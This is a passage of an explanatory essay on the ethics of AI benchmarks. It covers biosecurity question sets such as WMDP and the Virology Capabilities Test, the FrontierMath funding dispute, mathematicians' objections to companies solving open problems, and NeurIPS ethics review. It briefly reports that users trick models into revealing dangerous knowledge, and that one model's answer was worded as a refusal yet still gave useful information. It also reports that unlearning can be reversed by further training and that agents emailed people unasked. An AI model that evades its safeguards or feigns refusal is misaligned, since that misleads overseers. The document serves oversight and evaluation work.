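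If every agent benchmark that could conceivably bother someone had to wait for a committee, reviewers would have little time for cases like Zurich. A simpler process would start by asking developers whether the system can contact anyone, or change anything, outside the test environment. Developers whose benchmark runs on copies of websites with invented users could answer no and stop there, as could the chemists with their multiple-choice questions. Those who answer yes could then explain why a copy won't do, who has given permission and how they will stop the agent. Conferences can ask authors such questions, as NeurIPS began to do in 2026 with one about risks from agents' actions, but by then the agents have already sent the emails, so it is more useful to ask before the first run.

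A team that tests its agents only on invented users might never learn that people regard automated thank-you messages as spam, because invented users don't get angry. But Sage could have learned this from a few hundred volunteers who had agreed to receive odd messages from an AI system at some point in the next month.

Current American rules do not require a company or a small non-profit to ask these questions unless federal money or regulation is involved. In practice, the restraint came from whoever ran the project, site or conference. Linux's maintainers refused the university's patches, and the kernel's guidelines apply to anyone who sends a patch, whether or not the sender has an ethics committee. Reddit banned the accounts. ICLR's organisers could set terms for Sakana because Sakana had asked them beforehand. Nobody plays this role for ordinary email, so the people the AI Village agents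 wrote to could only complain afterwards.

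## Benchmarks that contain dangerous knowledge

When a benchmark tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger lies in the written questions and answers. To write them, experts have to include some of the dangerous knowledge, or something close to it. Running the test doesn't disturb strangers, as testing an AI agent can, because the model only answers questions on the tester's computer.

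A question about a difficult step can show the reader which step is difficult. The answer key may be more useful than the questions, because experts have checked it and a beginner can't easily tell good advice on the internet from bad. A large set sorted by topic can work as a syllabus even if every fact in it is already published, and someone could use it to train a model. The scores can also be risky because they show which models answer best on the subject.

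An ethics committee would not normally see such a benchmark, just as it would not see the chemists' school questions. If it did see one, the clause on long-range effects would require it to disregard misuse.

### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark

In 2024 a group led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a benchmark called Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and consultants wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions cover biology (1,520), computer security (2,225) and chemistry (412).

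The group wanted to encourage research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Companies usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but these models still have the knowledge, and users can often trick them into revealing it. Researchers needed a public test of whether the knowledge was gone.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is based on threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would take and where a model might help. Its questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and cover things near it, such as what someone would have to learn beforehand or a single component of a larger process. This is why the name includes "proxy".

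At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. If an expert flagged a question as sensitive, the group dropped it immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged the sensitivity of each question in those fields. Lawyers also checked the set against US export controls, which cover weapons and technical information about them. The experts judged the questions one at a time, which doesn't establish what a reader could learn from all of them together, although the group had also taken outside advice on which areas of biology to cover.

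The group removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private set to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. Both before and after unlearning, each of two models scored about the same on the private set as on the public one. One of them fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the public biology questions, where guessing would score 25. Two models are not much evidence, but if the result holds more widely, researchers lose little when a benchmark's writers withhold the most sensitive questions, because the milder ones measure nearly the same thing.

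GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 81.6 per cent on biology. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science, reports that several models now match or exceed experts on these questions. However, Li and colleagues warned that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon, and that many questions came from open-access papers the models had probably seen in training.

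Researchers still use WMDP to test unlearning. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on one unlearning method, describes a version with about 1,270 biology questions, fewer than in an earlier version. Anyone who downloaded the longer version still has the removed questions, just as researchers kept copies of the face datasets that universities had withdrawn.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

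The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025, contains questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. TIME reported that its creators came from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab, a Brazilian university and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, many of which include images. They left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous, and tried to write questions whose answers could not be found online, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

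Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a test-taker must pick every correct statement and no others. Four statements allow 15 possible answers and ten allow 1,023, so guessing rarely works. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on average on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the virologists.

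In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. It scored 52 per cent, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol got about 54 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published after the model's limited release in June. Models that anyone can download are about as good. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an American company that releases its models for download, covers 13 of them on the 107 questions without images in a revised version of the test. The best scored 56.4 per cent and experts 21.1 per cent. (The two sets of results come from different versions, so the difference between 54 and 56 means nothing.)

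The questions are not public. Major AI companies share them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to an Anthropic document quoted by TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities. Reflection, a much smaller company, also has them. SecureBio has kept its newer biology benchmarks private too, according to its *2025 in Review*.

### Publishing the scores

SecureBio publishes its scores for every model it tests on a public dashboard. A company can monitor and block users of a model that runs on its own computers, but it has no control over a model that people have downloaded. Li and colleagues also found that further training restored knowledge that their unlearning method had suppressed. A ranking of downloadable models by their knowledge of virology could therefore help a malicious reader choose one.

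Published scores probably give little extra help, because the leading models are only a few points apart and anyone can guess that the newest ones know the most. Without the scores, the public would not know that free models outscore virologists on a test written by virologists. Testers who worry about the ranking could report only whether each model beats the experts, which is what matters for policy.

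Testers have to be more careful with the models' answers. SecureBio quotes part of a GPT-5.5 response in its report, but replaces the aim of the request and the names of the recommended tools with descriptions in brackets. Readers can still see that the response contained useful information even though it was worded as a refusal.

### A trial with novices

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus.

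Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and a statistical model that pooled all five tasks suggested AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial is good evidence that a high score on such a test doesn't translate directly into help for a beginner, at least with the models of that time.

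The trial needed an ethics committee because it measured people. A commercial review board approved the plan, participants gave written consent, and they could leave without losing pay for the time they had spent. The researchers also used harmless materials and tasks that did not connect with one another, so nobody produced anything dangerous. (SecureBio's comparison of models with virologists also measured people, like the chemists' test of fifty undergraduates, and might need at least an exemption under American rules.)

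The review board's job was to protect the participants. A separate advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Human-subjects rules did not require this second review, and a team writing a question set could arrange one just as easily.

### The American rules on dangerous biology

The United States already reviews some biological research for the harm it might do to people outside the laboratory. The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), applies to work with a biological agent, such as a virus or a toxin, if the work could have serious consequences for society and could produce any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating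 an extinct one. An earlier policy relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, whereas the new one starts from the possible consequences.

Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project meets the definition. If it might, a panel of at least five life scientists at their institution analyses the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding it, the project goes to a single national review body, whose members must include experts in ethics, biosecurity and law enforcement. The government won't fund a project that meets the definition in full. It can bar institutions that break the rules from receiving federal life-science money for up to five years.

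This policy requires prior approval even though no human subjects are involved, and it does so because of a kind of harm that the Common Rule tells committees to leave aside. It counts an "information hazard" among the possible consequences. The common objection that reviewers can't foresee the effects of research is weaker here, because they only have to judge whether an experiment is likely to make a germ more dangerous, not how society will change, and biologists can often make that judgment.

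The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House is to set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. WMDP and VCT are sets of exam questions, which are even further from laboratory work than design software, so neither would trigger a review.

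The rules are also unfinished. A previous policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused dangerous research and called for a replacement within 120 days, according to NIH's *News & Announcements*. The replacement took more than fourteen months. It gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance, and the pause on federal funding continues until that guidance is out and the review system exists. The new policy mostly does not cover private research, and says Congress would have to act to stop all of it. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table".

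### Open or restricted release

Li and colleagues argue that private tests hold back research on safeguards and cover only a few of the ways someone might misuse a model. An open benchmark lets anyone find mistakes in the answer key or repeat a company's results. Reflection, for example, found a small scoring problem. Some models copied a dollar sign from the testing software's formatting instructions, which made the software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection corrected this for every model; otherwise, readers who saw only the scores would have thought those models knew less virology than they did.

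Secrecy also has a scientific advantage. Questions on the internet end up in training data, and a model's score means little if it has memorised the answers. Conferences such as NeurIPS, however, expect the data in dataset papers to be accessible. A group that keeps its questions private can still publish them later, but publication can't be undone.

The strongest reason to treat the two benchmarks differently is that one would add more than the other to what people can already find. WMDP's biology questions came largely from open-access papers, and experts had removed the most dangerous ones, so open release was defensible. VCT's writers looked for practical knowledge that isn't online. That makes it a better test but also makes the answer key more useful to someone with bad intentions, so restricting it is reasonable. SecureBio could still let a few independent university virologists examine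 the key and publish how many answers they dispute. The best models score around 55 per cent, and this review would help show whether some of their apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

### When companies decide

Companies that build AI models also run these tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release the models. Reflection's model scored 52 per cent on the VCT questions, far above the experts. The company rated the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds no material risk compared with similar models that people can already download. This reasoning is fair for one release, but if every company uses it, each new model can be slightly more capable than the last and still be rated "Limited", and nobody has to judge the total increase.

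Outside testers help, but they depend on companies for access to the models. SecureBio could test GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge only because OpenAI gave it early access and turned off the filters that block dangerous requests, though SecureBio kept control of its methods. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, urges the company to work with third parties on new tests and to conduct independent risk assessments.

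Independence is hard to find in such a small field. The Center for AI Safety helped create VCT and contributed to Anthropic's use of it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models. The Frontier Model Forum and another funder of Hong and colleagues' trial each had a seat on the board that authorised its publication. AI companies would welcome the trial's main result. Nothing suggests that the funders influenced it, and the researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. Still, funders with an interest in a trial's result should not help decide whether it is published.

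Outside review matters most when benchmark writers decide whether to publish a question set, because publication can't be reversed. They could ask two or three biosecurity experts who don't work for the company and didn't help write the test to read the whole set. They could then publish the experts' names and conclusions, so that the public would know if the company ignored the advice. The new national review body will have the right expertise and could also advise writers who ask, though the policy doesn't give it that job.

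## Mathematics as a benchmark: FrontierMath and the famous open problems

FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, contains nothing dangerous, unlike some biology tests, but access to its answers still caused a dispute. In January 2025 many of the mathematicians who had written it learned that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could read most of the solutions. In September 2026 mathematicians had a bigger dispute with AI companies over the use of famous unsolved problems to show how good a model is. In both cases, the mathematicians who complained thought the companies were damaging their profession. Neither dispute involved personal data, such as faces or medical records.

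### How mathematicians wrote FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had to be unpublished, and most would take a specialist hours or days. A computer had to be able to check the answer, which was usually a large number so that a model had less than a 1 per cent chance of guessing it. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems. The six leading models that Epoch tested each solved less than 2 per cent of them.

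A job advertisement offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, according to a comment under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post on the forum LessWrong that started the dispute. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or write them up in popular online editors, to prevent leaks. These precautions made it natural to assume that AI companies would not see the problems either.

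### What the contributors did not know

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath. The same day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch didn't write to the contributors, and the LessWrong post appeared a few weeks later.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake. The contract had prevented it from revealing who the funder was or that the funder could see the data. Epoch had told some mathematicians, but not all, that an AI laboratory was paying, and had not said which one. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written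 permission.

Besiroglu blamed the contract, but the later statement says that nothing in it stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was free to mention a company but not to name it. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor the most important fact from the start, and the contract doesn't excuse its failure to do so.

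Like the crowdworkers who label cyclists, the mathematicians were not human subjects, so no ethics committee would have asked what Epoch told them. But they had agreed to do the work without knowing whom it was for, and some might have refused had they known. One commenter on LessWrong thought that contributors had probably hoped to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and had instead given OpenAI a target. A mathematician's blog post, also called *FrontierMath*, makes a similar objection to the benchmark, whoever pays for it, because a hard and attractive test pushes companies to improve their models.

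It is hard to say how many mathematicians would have refused to write problems had they known of OpenAI's role. In May 2025, after that role had become public, Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write harder problems, as one of them recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Plenty of people were apparently willing to work on those terms, so the earlier secrecy looks unnecessary as well as wrong.

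### Could the test still be trusted?

OpenAI was in a similar position to competition organisers who enter their own contests, except that readers of its score didn't know this. Besiroglu answered that there was a verbal agreement not to train on the problems, but other commenters wanted it in writing. One contributor replied that a written agreement wouldn't be much more reassuring, since nobody outside the company could check, and people often train on data without noticing.

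The agreement also did not address a subtler issue, the use of the problems to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, confirmed that OpenAI had tested o3 on the problems. If a laboratory tests fifty versions of a model on the same problems and keeps the best, the problems have influenced the model even though it never trained on them. Rival companies could not do this because only OpenAI had the problems.

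Epoch's safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In January 2025 Epoch was still finalising the set, so nobody had yet used it to check the o3 score. The set is also rather small. A model that can solve 25 per cent of such problems would usually score anywhere from 13 to 37 per cent on 50 of them by chance. If prior access had raised its score on the other 250 to 35 per cent, the comparison would probably not be convincing evidence that access had helped. OpenAI would also receive the statements of the 50 problems, so it could in principle hire people to solve them.

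Complete secrecy is not possible either, at least for models that run on a company's own servers, because Epoch has to send the problems there. But Epoch can limit who sees them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that when Epoch tested a Google system in 2026, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could not watch.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Epoch could not reproduce OpenAI's figure of more than 25 per cent for o3. This shows why the first published score should have come from someone outside OpenAI. OpenAI did not necessarily cheat, since a company can give an unreleased model far more computing time than outsiders would.

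### Scores in late 2026

As of September 2025 the best average score on FrontierMath was 24.83 per cent, by GPT-5. By then Epoch had added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The top Tier 4 score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). By September 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2 per cent on the tier and GPT-6 Astra 97.6 per cent, which matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch still keeps private. Models have now solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch considers it saturated.

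In 2024 a second review of a sample of FrontierMath problems suggested errors in about one in 20, but in June 2026 Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI had noticed more mistakes than expected during its own testing, and Epoch then used two AI models to find suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. OpenAI's access was useful, but it would have been more useful to let a few mathematicians with no stake in the scores read the whole set two years earlier.

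### What the 25 medallists wrote

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Terence Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before.

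The signatories begin the declaration by conceding that AI systems have improved dramatically and can now solve major open problems in many fields. They later add that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study. But they object to companies solving mathematical problems "as a benchmark".

They then explain what the problems are for. Famous problems have served as landmarks. Until recently, when somebody solved one, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could get there without them. Other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving the problem was therefore only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. If a company's model produces the proof and the company goes on to the next problem, the solution no longer shows that anybody understands more than before. (It is the same trouble as with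 any proxy measure that people begin to pursue for its own sake.)

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gives a good example of what people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He took the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, which differ by 1, 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 6, 12 and 18, which differ by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row of *n*! (here 3 × 2 × 1). This did not help him prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when a teacher reached it.

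Companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or references to the earlier work they depend on, which raises questions of plagiarism. Ideas that no mathematician takes up never become part of the subject. Students lose problems that would have developed their skills. The medallists expect other scientific and creative professions to suffer the same harms.

The declaration says the issues "must be addressed urgently" by mathematicians, the companies and society, but it contains no rule that a company could follow or break. The Leiden Declaration, which another group of mathematicians had published in June, is more concrete. According to a University of Edinburgh summary, it calls for commercial AI work to meet the standards of academic research. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that it also objects to companies using particular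 mathematical tasks as misleading measures of a model's general reasoning.

### Replies from mathematicians and companies

Gowers agrees that there is a crisis but not that understanding is the main purpose of mathematics for everyone. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Others value solving problems as a means to understanding, and he thinks the subject has benefited from having both. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him. His reply fairly corrects the declaration's wording but does less to weaken its argument, because even a mathematician who cares most about solving problems gains nothing when a company solves them first.

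Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". Mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb. A community could study an AI system's proofs in the same way, but people wrote the classification proof over decades and knew why each part was there.

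In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about the companies but thinks mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with the care that the declaration describes. He also notes that the medallists complain about rushed announcements but admitted to rushing their own.

OpenAI responded on 21 September with *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, which describes an independent group to guide how the company reviews and communicates results. The same page reports that OpenAI's internal model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematics at once. The Association for Human Mathematics, which critics of the companies had founded a month earlier, objected in its *Statements* (2026) that the advisory group's first statement had opened by saying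 companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. Ten days after the release, OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

### How the work has changed

Mathematicians use these systems too, and many like them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes people proving in a day what used to take weeks or months. The declaration's signatories don't say that AI is simply bad for mathematics, and these benefits would contradict that claim.

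First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics, has now measured how well they cite earlier work. Mathematicians set it up partly because almost all the papers on the subject came from the companies, as one of its organisers, Daniel Spielman, told Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. In its October 2026 round, First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. The best system, which academics had built on top of Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of the academics' answers, and the experts found the writing weak throughout. This supports the medallists' complaint about attribution, and suggests that companies could fix much of the problem by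 spending more time and money on each proof, as the academics did.

The evidence on secrecy is thinner. In a passage that Willison quotes, Tao warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI that week of pressing him to leave a co-author from Anthropic off a result. He also asked whether the company had used his work with its coding tool, Codex, for its proof. These accusations come from one side, but they could make people more secretive whether or not they are true. Nobody has yet counted how many mathematicians have stopped sharing ideas.

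Tao also fears that companies are using up the good open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is mildly reassuring on this point. They chose 68 open problems from a list of 652 associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. Astra solved two and the other systems solved none. But companies can spend far more than $300 on a problem they care about, and they care most about the famous ones.

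### Ethics review or professional norms

An American ethics committee would have no role in this work, and it is not clear that anyone should have the power to forbid it. No one owns open problems, and mathematicians have always raced one another to solve them. A reviewer who forbade a proof because others wanted to find it themselves would keep the answer from everyone else, including engineers and physicists who might need it.

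Two of the complaints are different because they concern how a company gets or reports its result. Racing a rival is normal, but using what the rival typed into the company's own product would be a breach of trust, and users need an enforceable rule against it, in a contract or in law. Missing citations are a research integrity problem, which journals and referees already handle when academics are at fault. Park Han-woo, a dean at Yeungnam University in South Korea, takes a similar view in 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. He would rather have people who can explain, check and answer for what an AI system did than higher barriers to using it.

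A reviewer without a veto could still have asked Epoch four simple, useful questions about FrontierMath that require no mathematics: who is paying, who will see the problems and solutions, whether the contributors know this, and who will publish the first score. Epoch could have answered all four before it commissioned any problems. It has since promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part.

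Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's point that companies announcing solutions to open problems seldom report how many problems the model failed on, what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. A reviewer could also ask whether anyone is known to be close to a solution, whether the company has spoken to them, and who will write a proof that people can learn from. Asking about other people's work would have been worthwhile before the Navier–Stokes announcement, whether or not Buckmaster's accusations are true. None of these questions would keep a problem unsolved for students to practise on, and it is hard to think of one that would.

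Companies can still ignore the answers. If the Association for Human Mathematics has described the advisory group's position correctly, OpenAI set up a body to advise it and disregarded its main advice within about two weeks. The association urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott would have seriously threatened FrontierMath, which needed more than 60 mathematicians to write problems and others to check the answers. It is less of a threat now, because one mathematician picked the problems for the Erdős benchmark from a public list, and a program called Lean checks the proofs.

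## NeurIPS: ethics review when a paper or competition is submitted

A company that can ignore its own advisory group must still answer a leading conference's questions to publish a benchmark there. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which received 13,321 papers in 2023, has asked authors about the ethics of their work since 2020. Its reviewers, unlike American ethics committees, may consider what other people could do with a result. But except in competitions, they see the work only when it is finished.

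### Impact statements and the checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to write an impact statement covering good and bad effects. The conference had no public guidelines about which practices or outcomes raised ethical questions, and NeurIPS (2021) described the effort as an experiment.

*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) summarises four studies of these statements. Most of the researchers in one survey had spent less than two hours on the statement. Authors often described their work's contribution to the field and ignored the people it might affect, and they preferred to discuss good effects. Srikumar and colleagues point out that researchers may write the statement when the project is nearly over, so it is hard to know whether writing it changed anyone's plans.

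In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and social effects, which authors still complete in 2026. They may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, but discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit and leaves less room for results.

Critics object that such forms turn ethics into paperwork. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) makes this complaint about the NeurIPS checklist and adds that the checklist does not reach the papers' readers. NeurIPS publishes the checklist with each accepted paper, but places it after the references and appendices.

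*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) is a typical case. It analyses benchmarks for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as a patient's death. Its authors answer the question about the code of ethics by saying that they "fully adhere to the stated ethical principles", and they see no obvious or direct link to potential harms. The form's guidelines ask authors to consider what happens if the technology gives incorrect results, and doctors use survival models. The risk may be small here, but the answer doesn't show that the authors considered it.

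Language technology conferences have the same problem. In the checklists that Jinnath and Zhao analysed, 17.1 per cent of the authors who had to explain why they hadn't discussed risks left the space empty, more than for any other question. The figure was 3.1 per cent for authors who had to explain why they hadn't described their use of AI assistants. Jinnath and Zhao also found contradictions in 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists, or 15.5 per cent, although the figure in their abstract is 6 per cent.

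NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being frank about harms. This is a sensible way to address the fear that authors will hide problems, but it also means that an author who gives the question no thought loses very little.

### Flags, and who agrees with them

Both authors and reviewers consider whether a paper raises an ethical problem. The ordinary reviewers, who judge technical merit, can flag a paper for an ethics reviewer. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that they flagged 265 of 9,122 papers that year. The organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning.

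In many cases the ethics reviewers only asked the authors to discuss the issue. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight got in. Of the 9,122 submissions, they rejected one because its authors could not realistically have made the changes in time. Some researchers fear that ethics review will restrict free inquiry. Bengio and colleagues replied that the process was meant to be "educational, not prohibitive", and the single rejection supports this.

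A more serious problem was that reviewers disagreed about which papers to flag. As part of an experiment on the consistency of peer review, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flags would have overlapped on fewer than one paper on average, so the reviewers were not just guessing. Still, each committee flagged only about one in eight of the papers that the other flagged.

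The ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. The percentages in the retrospective imply that, when two of them read the same paper, both found an ethical issue in about 39 per cent of cases and neither did in 35 per cent. They disagreed in the remaining 26 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The ethics reviewers were therefore reasonably consistent, but which papers reached them depended heavily on luck.

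The organisers caught some of the papers that reviewers had not flagged by searching the submissions for keywords. These included papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, and papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn, such as the Duke video of people walking across campus. The organisers recommended making the search routine because it does not depend on a reviewer noticing the problem.

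### Benchmarks and the code of ethics

In 2021 the organisers at first left the new datasets and benchmarks track out of the ethics review. They added it late, reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and the conference rejected one partly on ethical grounds.

The benchmark track turned out to be the part of the conference that most needed ethics review. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 81 papers in the track and ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31. They rated 25 of these problems serious. In four more cases, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance and left the decision to the track's chairs. The problems included consent, privacy and the scraping of data from the web.

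NeurIPS adopted a full Code of Ethics in 2023, after a provisional one in 2022. In 2023 reviewers flagged 11 per cent of benchmark papers and 3.2 per cent of main-track papers for ethics review (NeurIPS, 2023). The benchmark rate had been 25 per cent in 2022, and the organisers took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

They may be right, but the figures are uncertain. The 2023 organisers count 112 flagged benchmark papers for 2022, while their predecessors counted 81. The lower count gives a 2022 rate of 18 per cent, so the rate fell whichever count is used. But the track had more than doubled in size, and reviewers may have become less inclined to flag papers.

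The code covers both how researchers work and the possible consequences of their research. Under the version in the main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), researchers who build a dataset about real people should ask for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. They should not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it, and they should have evidence for any claim that their data represent everyone. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

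Researchers who work with human participants must follow their institution's procedure. If it has none, they may use an informal equivalent, such as a review by colleagues. Luccioni and colleagues explained in 2022 that NeurIPS did not insist on committee approval because access to committees varies so much between countries. (The conference does get approval from an Institutional Review Board for its own experiments on how reviewers work.)

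### How review works in 2026

The 2026 review form lists eight areas of major concern, including human subjects, privacy and consent, safety and security, and human rights. Reviewers should flag a paper when they need an expert's help. If the problem is clear, they should raise it directly with the area chair, the senior reviewer who handles the paper.

In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS asks each reviewer to read up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July, two months after the papers were submitted. The reviewer describes the risks and recommends changes, and the authors can reply. The programme committee (the ordinary reviewers and the chairs above them) then decides whether to accept the paper. It may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but this is rare, and in past cases the conference gave the authors guidance and invited them to submit again.

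Counting these rejections understates the system's influence, because ordinary reviewers may also give the lowest score to a paper with "unaddressed ethical considerations", and papers rejected this way can't be told apart from other rejections. In 2021 the conference accepted 16 per cent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 per cent of all papers. Some of that gap is unrelated to ethics, since reviewers had flagged some papers only because they disliked them.

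NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper. This spares researchers the kind of public anger that the GermEval organisers met, but outsiders can't easily check whether the ethics reviewers do their job well.

At ACM FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability, the programme chairs study each flagged paper and may bring in reviewers with the right expertise only after confirming that the concern is real. The same step at NeurIPS in 2021 might have spared the ethics reviewers many of the papers in which neither reviewer found a problem, but it would not have helped with papers that nobody flagged.

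### What a benchmark's authors must now state

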